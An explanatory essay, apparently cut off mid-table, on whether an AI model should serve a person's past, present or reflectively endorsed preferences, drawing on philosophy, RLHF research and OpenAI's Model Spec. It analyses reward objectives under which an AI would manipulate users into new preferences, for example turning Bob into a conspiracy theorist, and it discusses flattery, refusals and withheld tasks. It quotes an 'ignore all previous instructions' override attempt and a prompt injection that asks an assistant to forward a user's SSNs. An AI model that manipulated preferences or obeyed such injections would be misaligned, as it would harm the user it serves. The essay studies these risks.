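# Current, future or reflectively endorsed preferences: which should an AI assistant serve?

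## What does it mean to serve a person whose preferences change?

An AI assistant answers questions, gives advice and, increasingly, carries out tasks for a person, such as ordering groceries, booking travel and drafting letters. The person's preferences change, some within an hour and some over decades, and an assistant that talks with them every day may cause part of the change. Yet researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, usually describe the goal as satisfying the person's preferences, as though the person had one fixed set.

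*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard all that and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot follow both instructions, and the second doesn't obviously cancel the first, because the first was about exactly this kind of situation.

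Suppose instead that developers trained the assistant to maximize Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raised her satisfaction more than urging her to eat well. The assistant would soothe her, and Alice would go on eating badly, no longer feeling guilty and truly content. When she made the first request, she would have found this outcome horrifying.

There are at least four candidates for what the assistant should serve. Alice's *initial preferences* are what she wanted when the assistance began (or, for an AI trained on her feedback, when she gave the feedback). She wanted no fast food, whatever she says later. Her *present preferences* are what she wants at the time of the request, usually as the request expresses it. Here, she wants a burger tonight. Her *post-interaction preferences* are the ones she has after dealing with the assistant, including any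 change it caused. In the darker version of the story, she then wants fast food without guilt. *Reflective endorsement* is the approval she would give after thinking well with the relevant information. Nobody in the story has asked for it. A well-informed Alice might hold to her diet, or she might conclude that a burger a month does her no harm and that she gave her first instruction in a panic.

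### Preferences, desires, values and welfare

A desire is a pull toward something, and a person's desires can conflict. A preference is a comparison between options, so Alice may desire both the burger and the salad and still prefer the burger. A value is a more lasting conviction about what matters, such as health or loyalty. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) arranges these attitudes in layers, from short-term wants through practical goals and commitments tied to a person's identity up to abstract values, and stresses that the layers coexist and can conflict. So a person may sometimes seem to have changed their mind when they haven't. Alice may have wanted burgers and valued her health all along, with only the balance between them shifting from hour to hour.

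Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. An assistant can lower a person's welfare by satisfying a preference, most simply when the person has the facts wrong. For example, someone might order a dish without knowing that it contains nuts they are allergic to. People also have preferences about things they will never experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* mentions the pharaoh Cheops, who wanted a big funeral. The philosopher J.J.C. Smart imagined a pleasure machine that feeds its user enjoyable illusions. If welfare is pleasure, an assistant devoted to welfare has reason to connect a person to the machine even if that person would rather not be connected.

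Defining a good life as one that goes well to the extent that the person gets what they prefer doesn't settle which preferences to serve when those preferences depend on the choice being made. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives the example of someone considering marriage who knows that they will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. If preferences set the standard of well-being, that standard changes with the choice. An assistant advising this person therefore gains nothing by asking what is good for them instead of what they prefer, unless it has an account of the good that doesn't rest on preferences. If it has one, it must also deal with cases where the person disagrees with that account.

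### Two dates on every preference

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare sorted preferences by when a person has them and what time they are about. A *now-for-now* preference is a present preference about the present, such as wanting a glass of water now. A *now-for-then* preference is a present preference about a later time, such as wanting now to get up at six tomorrow. A *then-for-then* preference is one I will have at that later time about what happens then. At six tomorrow, I may well prefer to stay in bed.

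Preferences held at different times conflict only if they are about the same time. Someone who wants coffee at breakfast and wine at dinner has changing preferences but no conflict. Alice's first instruction expresses a now-for-then preference about later meals, while her fast-food order expresses a then-for-then preference about one of those meals. The rule "do what she wants now" is therefore incomplete, because on the day of her first request, part of what she wanted concerned the later evening.

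Hare gave priority to what people want for the time they are in. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes him as saying that we should always have an overriding preference now for maximizing the satisfaction of our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. Hajdin comments that this requirement can easily look ad hoc, and Hare himself wavered, since he also wrote that a full account would give weight to all preferences. The rule also doesn't automatically favor giving Alice her burger. If she falls seriously ill in a few years, she will have then-for-then preferences about how she feels that day, and these count just as much.

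Hare's three labels leave out preferences about the past. Bricker, in *Prudence*, describes a man who sets himself goals in his youth, achieves all of them, and in old age looks back with disgust at a youth he thinks he wasted. By then, nobody can act on his preference. A friend or an assistant who had foreseen it might have acted on it earlier, but would have had to choose between serving the young man's ambitions and serving the old man's preference.

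### What kind of change it is

When a person's preference changes because of new information, the old and new preferences hardly conflict. For example, a man asks his assistant to book a fish restaurant, learns that its kitchen is closed this week, and wants the place next door instead. He still wants dinner with a friend, and he would have asked for the place next door earlier had he known about the closure. The case is harder only if the assistant chose which facts to show him.

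A passing temptation is a different kind of preference change. Suppose a student who planned to study until ten asks at nine for one more episode of a series. Economists attribute many such reversals to present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever is immediate, and hunger or arousal can have similar effects. The new preference is brief, and the student often saw it coming and may regret it by morning. Both preferences are recent and concern the same hour, and the student has learned nothing new that would help choose between them.

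When preferences drift slowly, it is usually clear that an assistant should serve the current ones. Someone who wanted an apartment near the nightclubs at 25 might want a quiet street at 40, and an assistant that kept suggesting nightclubs would be out of date. The question is harder when a choice made in youth binds the older person, as with a tattoo or a pension plan, or when the later self condemns what the earlier self did with those years, as with Bricker's man.

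People sometimes deliberately try to change their own preferences. Suppose a woman who finds opera dull asks an assistant to play her an hour of it every week because she wants to become someone who loves it. Playing what she currently enjoys would defeat her project, but playing opera would serve a preference she doesn't have yet. This problem is milder than the temptation case because her request and her long-term aim agree on what to play tonight.

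The question is hardest when the assistant itself causes the change. For example, a man asks for a morning news digest, and the assistant selects stories he is likely to open. A year later, he cares about little except crime stories and wants more of them. He is sincerely satisfied with the digest, but it shaped the preferences he uses to judge it. Influence is not always bad, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it may be the main reason for using teaching assistants and therapy chatbots. But a person's approval after the change is not enough to distinguish a tutor's influence from that of the crime digest.

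Real cases mix these kinds. Kanwal and Tran report that in many experiments, people came to value an option more after choosing it, chiefly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant may therefore strengthen a user's weak preference just by carrying out their request.

### How much people change, and how badly they foresee it

The best-known evidence comes from *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013), which surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, mostly through the website of a French television show. Some participants reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. The researchers compared each age group's predictions with the reports of people ten years older, so that 30-year-olds looking forward and 40-year-olds looking back described the same decade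 of life. Participants predicted less change than the older group reported in personality (7,519 people), core values (2,717) and preferences such as favorite food, music and hobby (7,130). The gap in values and preferences shrank with age but remained among the oldest participants. In an experiment with 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favorite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see the band that was their favorite ten years ago perform next week.

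These results could reflect bad foresight or bad memory. The psychologists had no follow-up data on their own participants, so they used an American survey that had measured 3,808 adults' personalities twice, about a decade apart. They computed how closely the two measurements agreed, with higher numbers meaning less change. Agreement was 0.52 for actual change in the survey, 0.51 for change as their own participants recalled it, and 0.65 for change as participants predicted it. On this comparison, participants remembered roughly the right amount of change but predicted too little.

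Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, questioned this evidence. The two surveys used different personality scales. If people expect to change but can't tell whether they will become shyer or more sociable, their best guess is to mark no change. The researchers had also asked 1,163 people how much they would change or had changed "as a person" and found the same gap, which answers part of this objection. The concert comparison is weaker still, because people know what their old favorite band went on to record and may have seen it several times already.

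Later work suggests that inflated memories are an unlikely source of the original gap. Urminsky and co-authors compared predicted, actual and recalled change, and found that people on average underestimated change both when predicting it and when recalling it. They especially neglected changes for the worse. People can also get the direction of change wrong. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, which followed people for 13 years, participants came to care more about a partner's status and resources but believed they had come to care less.

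Over shorter spans, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, asked 160 people to name an upcoming new experience and rate six preferences it might affect, before the event and again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the events that took place or were underway, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The figure rises to 45.7% with a cutoff of two points, and it is not adjusted for how much people's ratings vary when nothing has happened. Nearly all the participants were under 40, and most worked in data annotation or AI training.

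All this counts against long-range instructions from people who assume they won't change. It counts less against Alice's instruction, which she gave because she correctly predicted that she would want something else.

### Whose rating the assistant learns from

Developers shape most chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model answers a large set of prompts, and people judge the answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists the usual forms of judgment: a yes or no, a score on a scale, a ranking of several answers, or a written comment. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments so that it can score new answers. The language model produces more answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because,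 as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, having a person reward each action directly takes too much effort and slows the learning down.

The raters are often hired workers rather than the eventual users, which is a separate problem. But even if Alice rated every answer herself, her ratings would depend on when she gave them. She might rate the fast-food order as she places it, the next morning, or after her next blood test, and reward models trained on these different ratings would produce different assistants.

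Carroll and colleagues formally model preferences that an AI's actions can change, and classify existing training methods by whether they serve the person's initial or final self. Standard RLHF resembles serving the final self, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them, including through flattery. Learning a reward model once and then training against it for a long time resembles serving the initial self, because the reward model doesn't reflect later changes in the person's preferences. Both descriptions can fit one assistant, because the ratings are collected after the rater has read the answer but long before the user's preferences next change.

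People's ratings of a conversation can change over time. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends, and again when it detects a related event such as a booking confirmation. In two weeks, eight participants produced 182 conversations, 71 of which received a second rating. Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downward, and participants said this was because of what they found when they checked the answers. The sample was very small, and the effect on trust was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). *RLHS (2025)* tested training models on simulated hindsight instead of immediate feedback. The models trained on hindsight got lower immediate satisfaction scores than those trained on immediate feedback, but did better on later ratings and on a measure of how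 much the user benefited.

An assistant that remembers its user faces the same problem after training. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) observes that an assistant that learns only from past preferences gives all the weight to the user's past selves and none to future ones. Li and colleagues tested 25 models on simulated histories in which a life event had changed what the user wanted, but the user hadn't said so. When the models erred, they picked the outdated preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly. This bias was small on average, but all 25 models showed it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, also struggled on a smaller set of such questions, even when the researchers gave them only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage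 points, respectively.

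## Why not simply do what the person asks for now?

The simplest rule for an assistant is to do what the person wants now. Under this rule, the assistant orders Alice's burger despite her earlier instruction. Nearly all defenders of the rule treat it as a default, so the assistant needs a special reason to do anything else.

The default is to do what the person means, and their literal words are only evidence of that. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant followed the words but frustrated the user's present preference. Correcting such a misreading still serves the present self, unlike sending Alice a salad because she will be glad of it tomorrow.

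### Who knows best and who decides

People usually know their own situation better than anyone advising them. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than others can, and that outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. An assistant also rarely knows the user's full situation, their intent or what they will do with the answer, as OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. Alice may have had good news from her doctor that morning, or she may be ordering for her brother.

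This argument depends on who has the better information, so it can fail. Unlike Mill's outsiders, an assistant that has handled someone's shopping for three years has a record of which midnight purchases the person returned, and the person may have forgotten most of them. But records go out of date, and the models that Li and colleagues tested erred slightly toward outdated preferences. An old record gives the assistant good reason to ask a question, but less reason to overrule what the person has just said.

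Another argument rests on the person's right to decide, not on how much the assistant knows. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's authority over their own life to a nation's authority over its territory. A foreign power violates a country's sovereignty even if it would govern better, and even if the incursion is small. Similarly, competent adults have the right to make choices that mainly concern themselves, including bad ones. Feinberg puts this right ahead of the person's own good when the two conflict. On his view, an assistant would have no authority to decide Alice's dinner even if it could predict her regret perfectly.

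But Mill and Feinberg were mostly concerned with coercion, and declining to help is not coercion. A friend who won't drive Alice to the burger restaurant leaves her free to walk there. Respecting her sovereignty therefore seems to rule out blocking her card, but not declining to place the order. This difference shrinks as people hand more of their affairs to one assistant. If it runs Alice's phone, payments and deliveries, its refusal may come close to stopping her from getting the burger. A friend can also usually excuse a refusal by saying they have their own life and conscience to attend to, an excuse the assistant lacks.

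### Requests can be checked

Alice's request leaves a record, so she, the developer or an outside auditor can check what the assistant did against it. Nobody can check it against what she would have wanted after a week of calm thought, because she never did that thinking. If the assistant orders a salad and cites her considered wishes, she can disagree, but she can't show that it made a mistake.

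This makes a general license to override requests dangerous. Suppose Alice protests that she really does want the burger. The assistant can attribute her protest to hunger or, if she still protests after eating, to pride. Isaiah Berlin similarly argued in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) that rulers who claim to speak for people's "real" selves can ignore what those people want, and even oppress them, while claiming to set them free.

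This can happen even if the assistant isn't malicious. A company that earns more from longer conversations might train a model that sincerely estimates that most users would, on reflection, like to talk longer. But the danger comes mainly from how broad the license is. A narrow exception that outsiders can check, such as one for people who show clear signs of mania, leaves much less room for such reasoning.

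### Sugden's case against purified preferences

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that there is always a truer preference behind the one a person expresses. Small changes in presentation can change what people choose. In an example that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made famous, cafeteria customers choose different food depending on how the cafeteria arranges it. Some economists try to work out what each customer would choose without errors of reasoning, lapses of attention or weak self-control, and judge the arrangement by that standard. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden argued in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that the method assumes that human psychology merely hides the stable preferences of a rational agent inside each person.

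To test the assumption, they imagined a customer with unlimited reasoning, attention and self-control. He might still want cake when the cake is in front of him and fruit when the fruit is. Wanting something more when he can see it is not a logical error, so he could reason perfectly and still have different desires in the two situations. If so, removing his errors doesn't reveal what he "really" prefers.

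Sugden instead judges arrangements by the opportunities they give people, a view he sets out most fully in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). Each person has reason to want more chances to get whatever they turn out to want, even if their wants are inconsistent over time. He has in mind someone who accepts her past and future choices as her own, whether or not she now approves of them. An assistant built on this idea would keep both the burger and the salad available to Alice and let her choose each evening.

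The argument is strong against an assistant that claims to have discovered Alice's hidden, consistent preferences. It applies less to plain factual mistakes, because an allergic diner who doesn't know a dish contains nuts isn't expressing a taste that varies with context. It also gives limited guidance on how to present options. An assistant that picks three restaurants out of four hundred must list one first, and a rule in favor of more opportunity doesn't determine which. Some people also ask for fewer options, as Alice did when she gave her self-binding instruction.

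### How OpenAI applies the default

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec implements this default by ranking instructions. "Root" rules come first, and nobody in a conversation can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from the developer who built the application, instructions from the user, and finally guidelines, which even hints from context can override. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence. The assistant should therefore follow Alice's later request for a burger, unless her earlier self-binding instruction has some special standing.

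In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI justifies this by the value of human autonomy and intellectual freedom, which it had already stressed in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the announcement of an earlier version. It also argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. OpenAI therefore prefers a small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults that users and developers can change.

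In the Spec's examples, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get it without a preface on ethics, and a user who asks whether to break up with a boyfriend should get help thinking it over, but not a verdict. OpenAI also requires an assistant carrying out tasks to stay within the limits it has agreed with the user, even if stepping outside them seems to be in the user's best interest. For instance, an assistant advising someone about a conflict with a colleague must never message the colleague on its own initiative.

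OpenAI released a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the change was made because, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't address. The new version groups the guidance under five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. According to passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that only follows instructions literally, or aims at immediate approval, fails people in the cases they didn't anticipate. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its judgment for theirs. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and it may raise these points, but it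 must not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as a decision the user has already made.

Under the Spec, the assistant can help users reflect on a choice, but their actual decision still has authority. Mowshowitz summarizes the position as warning people that they are being idiots and then letting them be idiots. He considers the new version similar in philosophy to the old one, with essentially the same ranking of instructions. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Those cases matter here because the principle is easy to accept until the stakes are high and a warning doesn't change the user's mind.

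### The flight to Iceland

One example in the October 2025 version openly departs from the default. A user says they feel incredible after two nights without sleep, are getting closer to universal truths, and need to see the Northern Lights to "connect the final dots". They ask for the cheapest direct flights to Iceland tomorrow. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant acknowledges the user's energy, observes that they have slept very little and may be deciding impulsively, and encourages them to rest and talk to a professional or someone they trust. It doesn't list any flights, and an answer that cheerfully supplies them counts as a violation.

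OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that the company added this guidance in October 2025, when it extended its section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. The section is at root level, so the user can't switch it off by insisting, but the general advice to point out conflicts with a user's long-term goals is only a guideline. The Spec allows plenty of foolish choices, so the foolishness of flying to Iceland can't explain the difference. OpenAI seems to doubt that the request shows what the person has decided in a normal state.

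The assistant may be wrong about this, since it has only a few sentences to go on and someone who has stayed up for two nights may simply be excited. Many real cases would be harder than this example, in which sleeplessness, elation, cosmic insight and sudden travel all appear in one message. Withholding the flights also does little to stop a determined person, who can find them on another site within a minute. The refusal mostly adds a short delay and a suggestion to involve someone who knows the user.

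### Following the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, rejects the assumption that an assistant should aim to satisfy preferences. They argue that preferences only partly capture the many values and reasons behind them, and that people may have no settled ranking of options that matter in different ways. In their view, an assistant should follow normative standards suited to its social role, and the people with a stake in those standards should negotiate and agree on them.

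In an example from OpenAI, a developer sets up a math tutor for a ninth-grade student and tells it to give hints but no solutions. The student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. The tutor should keep giving hints. OpenAI's reason is that the developer's instruction outranks the student's. On the role view, the tutor withholds the solution because good tutors do, and that reason would still apply if the student had set up the tutor without a developer. The role view also explains why a delivery app and a diet coach might need to respond differently to the same burger order.

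Relying on a role's norms works least well for a general-purpose assistant, which may act as a tutor, secretary and confidant within an hour and has no settled professional norms of its own. Established norms are also not always a safe guide. In a 1961 survey by Donald Oken, about 90% of physicians preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Novack and colleagues repeated the survey in the late 1970s, 97% preferred to tell them. Medical norms shifted toward informing patients and letting them decide. So the norms of a good role may require deference to present wishes, in which case the two views differ more in their justification for deference than in practice.

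OpenAI has adopted part of the role view. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the new Spec's value of care, models should follow relevant social and professional norms. But care is one of five values, within a ranking of instructions that OpenAI wrote, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all the relevant stakeholders to settle the norms.

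### Agreeable and challenging chatbots

What people like in the moment may not help them most. In an experiment with 438 participants, Hall and Hart (2026) found that people preferred an agreeable chatbot but reported learning more from one that challenged them. A developer who trained a model only on these preferences would build the agreeable chatbot, and users who came to learn would learn less.

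The experiment measured how much people thought they had learned, which can differ from how much they actually learned. In a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, physics students at Harvard learned more in active classes than in polished lectures but felt that they had learned less, apparently because the active classes took more effort. If effort has the same effect in conversations with a chatbot, people may even underrate how much they learn from the challenging chatbot, but this is a guess that only a test of what participants had learned could settle.

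The result counts more against treating what people enjoy as their present preference than against doing what they ask. If someone asks for the best objections to their business plan, an assistant that flatters them isn't doing what they asked. But most people paste in the plan and ask what the assistant thinks, without saying whether they want criticism. The developer must then decide what the assistant should assume by default.

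OpenAI assumes that users' long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking, and tells its models not to flatter. A user who wants only encouragement can ask for it. This is a reasonable starting point, and Hall and Hart's result supports it. But it isn't neutral between a person's present wishes and their longer-term aims, because when the user hasn't stated a preference, OpenAI relies on a view of what people would want for themselves. The policy stays close to the default of doing what the person asks only because the user can override it with a sentence.

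### Warning, asking and slowing down

Defenders of the default can accept much of this, because an assistant can raise concerns and still do what the person asks. Mill thought that someone about to take a risk should hear about the danger, and he approved of labels on poisons because any buyer would want to know that the contents are poisonous. A warning informs the person's decision without making it for them.

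In one of the Spec's examples, a user fed up with missing promotions plans to quit tomorrow and asks for a resignation letter. The assistant remembers that they are saving for a house and that a stable income is a priority. OpenAI wants it to pause before drafting the letter, mention the savings goal and suggest other paths. OpenAI's general rule is that the assistant should note such a conflict briefly, without becoming persistent or argumentative, and respect the user's decision once they understand the concern.

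Even this mild intervention makes the user ask twice for the letter. The savings goal may also be out of date if, for example, they gave up on the house last month. An assistant could instead draft the letter and put the warning above it, which would inform the user just as well. Withholding the draft is therefore justified only if the extra step makes people think, and that claim needs evidence.

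Asking has limits too. OpenAI warns that if the assistant asks for confirmation at every trivial step, users may start approving everything by habit, and then the one confirmation that matters won't protect them. Warnings can also steer users, since the assistant chooses which consequences to mention. If it mentions the income someone would lose by quitting a job but never how miserable the job makes them, it is arguing for staying.

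Often the best option is to do what the person asks in a way they can undo. When a user wants six months of promotional emails deleted, OpenAI suggests offering to archive them instead. The user gets a clean inbox now and can still recover a receipt later. Mowshowitz notes that in the October 2026 version, OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so users can explicitly waive it. That fits the default, but it also lets a hurried user give up a protection that mainly benefits them later.

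### When the default lapses

Mill's exception is close to the Iceland case. In his example, a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man wants to cross and does not want to fall into the river. If he knows that the bridge is only risky, others may warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited to reflect properly. The manic user is arguably too excited in this sense.

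Feinberg made the exception more systematic. He allowed interference with a choice that harms only the chooser if it isn't voluntary enough, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion, manipulation, intoxication, exhaustion and severe time pressure all make a choice less voluntary. He also required a choice to be more voluntary when the possible harm was more serious and harder to reverse. So Alice's hunger is nowhere near enough to justify interfering with her choice of a burger, but hunger and a sleepless night might justify asking her a question before she sells her house.

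Some limits apply however voluntary the request is. OpenAI's models should refuse to help build a bomb however calmly the user has thought about it, because the harm falls on others. In December 2025, OpenAI also added principles for users aged 13 to 17 that call for safer alternatives and for involving trusted adults when a credible risk arises. And sometimes the request isn't the user's at all. In another of the Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article that contains a hidden instruction to search their email for "SSN" (Social Security number) and forward the results to a stranger. The assistant should check with the user before acting on it.

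Manipulation is the hardest of these conditions to apply when the assistant may be the manipulator. If the assistant hid facts to make someone want a product, it should not defer to the resulting request, and OpenAI forbids such steering. The case of the man with the morning news digest is less clear. Nobody lied to him or rushed him, he is sober, and he knows what he is asking for. His request for more crime news passes the usual tests of voluntary choice, but the stories selected for his digest over a year helped produce it.

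## What would an AI do if it optimized for the earlier, the current or the later self?

To train an assistant, developers have to turn "serve this person" into a numerical measure that training can increase. Once they have chosen one, anyone can work out what an AI that was very good at increasing it would do, and whether it would change the person in the process. Carroll and colleagues do this for eight candidate measures. Their examples are tiny, mostly one person with two states of mind and an AI with two possible actions, so they can show that a measure can fail but not how often it would.

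### A model in which the person can change

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process, which describes a series of decisions. It has a set of *states* the world can be in, a set of *actions*, a rule for how likely each next state is after each action, and a *reward function* that scores every step. For a grocery assistant, a state might be the contents of the fridge and the remaining budget, and the actions would be the possible orders. A *policy* is a plan that gives an action for every situation. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*. The model has a single reward function that never changes, so it cannot represent Alice changing her mind.

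A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) can represent a person whose preferences change. Besides the state of the world, s, it includes the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects their judgments, including beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function. R(θ; s, a, s′) is the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to a step in which the AI takes action a in state s and state s′ follows. The person in θ scores every step, including those that happen while they are in another cognitive state, just as a sober man can have firm views about what a bartender should serve him once he is drunk.

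Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available method for learning preferences would output if someone ran it on that person now. Such methods pick up hunger, bias and false beliefs along with preferences. So a man who no longer wants breakfast because he has just eaten may count as having a new reward function, although nobody would say he had changed his mind.

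The cognitive state could instead be part of the state of the world, with a single reward function that depends on it. This might make the extra machinery unnecessary, but someone would still have to decide how the function scores a step that today's self hates and tomorrow's self will love. The most natural choice is to use the score of the self that exists at the time, which is already one of the contested answers.

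### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob's AI system can either do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing for a step, he goes back to normal. His two selves score the AI's actions as follows, whichever state he is in.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged Bob's score | +10 | −100 |
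| Changed Bob's score | −100 | +100 |

Unchanged Bob thinks the best policy is never to show him the material, even if he has somehow become a believer, while changed Bob thinks the best policy is always to show it. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no single policy is best according to every self the person could become. We can't say what the AI should do without choosing which self's scores to use.

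One option is *real-time reward*, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob hasn't changed yet, and each later one scores 100 because he has. Over H steps, influencing Bob scores −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), while doing nothing scores 10H. With a horizon of two steps, influence scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. With three steps the scores are 100 and 30, and the gap grows with H, so for any horizon of three steps or more, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

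*Initial reward* scores every step by the preferences Bob had at the start. If he starts out unchanged, showing him the material for H steps scores −100H and doing nothing scores 10H, so the AI leaves him alone, which seems right. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his preferences, constant exposure scores 100H. If he later stopped being one by chance, the best policy under this objective would be to make him one again, whatever he then said about it. Learning his preferences afresh every few months needn't prevent this lock-in, because a Bob who is still a conspiracy theorist will again say he wants the material.

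*Final reward* scores the whole history by Bob's final preferences. It favors influence even more than real-time reward does, because once the AI converts Bob, his earlier objections no longer count. Changed Bob gives +100 even to the first exposure, which he hated at the time. Constant exposure therefore scores 100H, compared with 10H for restraint, so influencing Bob is optimal even with a horizon of one step.

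Most readers will side with unchanged Bob, but they can't justify that choice from the scores alone. In a parallel story, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but energized Diana is glad of them and wants the AI to nudge her even when she is tired. The scores and transitions are the same as in Bob's case, yet many people would now side with the changed self, or at least hesitate. Any formula that uses only scores and transitions must treat the two cases alike, because it leaves out the facts about exercise and conspiracy theories that distinguish them.

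### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can give the AI a reason to change someone, even though the person's new preferences have no effect on how it scores a step. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate the life.

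Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep encouraging him for as long as it runs, because the ambitious man he was at the start scores every step of a poet's life highly. The poet he becomes scores each of those steps at −10. Living the life he wanted puts him off it, so the assistant has moved his preferences away from the ones it was serving. It should still keep encouraging him, however miserable the later Derek is.

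Some people won't count this as a failure, because Derek accepted in advance that poetry might not make him happy. But he may have imagined himself unhappy and still wanting to be a poet, and the assistant keeps encouraging him long after he has stopped wanting it.

Optimizing for initial reward can also prevent changes that would otherwise have happened. Suppose developers learn Charlie's preferences for a therapy chatbot while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, then train the chatbot to maximize his long-term reward according to those preferences. The chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if Charlie was about to start questioning them.

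Carroll and colleagues also consider a version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which a human and a robot make soup together. Each soup takes three onions and one plate, and the player comes to enjoy whichever job they do. A player who likes only carrying onions can therefore enjoy three deliveries per soup, while one who likes only carrying plates can enjoy one. If the player starts out liking plates, a robot that maximizes real-time reward does best to block the plates until the player carries onions and learns to like it. A robot that maximizes initial reward does best to keep the player away from the onions, even when carrying one would help make the soup, in case the player comes to like carrying them.

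### Would it help to plan less far ahead?

Bob's AI left him alone when it planned only two steps ahead, so a short horizon may look like a cure. The extreme version is *myopic reward*, which counts only the present self's score for the next step. A myopic AI would never convert Bob, because the first exposure costs 100 and the later gains don't enter the calculation. (If he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep feeding him the material.)

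Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem (their Theorem 1) that supports this hope up to a point. Suppose a person can change in only one way, the change is permanent, and only the AI can bring it about. Suppose also that the changed person, by their own scores, could average more per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could by theirs. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person. No one-time objection by the earlier self is large enough to prevent this, because the later gains keep adding up. If the changed self averages one point more per step, a one-time loss of 1,000 points is made up after about 1,000 steps.

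The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he can go back to normal, but the same arithmetic applies. The theorem also doesn't require the change to be bad, so it holds equally for a tutor who gives a student a lasting love of mathematics.

But some harmful influence raises scores immediately. Suppose a news feed can show either ordinary news or clickbait. A reader who still trusts the feed scores clickbait higher in the moment, but is then disillusioned and scores everything lower. A myopic AI serves the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead serves the news because it takes the later scores into account. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon can also make slower strategies possible, such as building up an addictive habit.

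In some cases, influence is worthwhile only over a medium-length horizon. Carroll and colleagues construct an example where restraint earns 1 point per step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward falling by 1 each step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. A developer could lengthen or shorten the horizon to avoid influence, but would have to know those numbers first.

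It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the user would go on watching in that session. If a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session, even though it picks only one video at a time.

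The table shows what the best policy would be in each of the three cases.

| What the AI maximizes | Bob, starting unchanged | Derek | The news reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Convert him, if the horizon is at least three steps | Leave him alone | News, with clickbait only at the last step |
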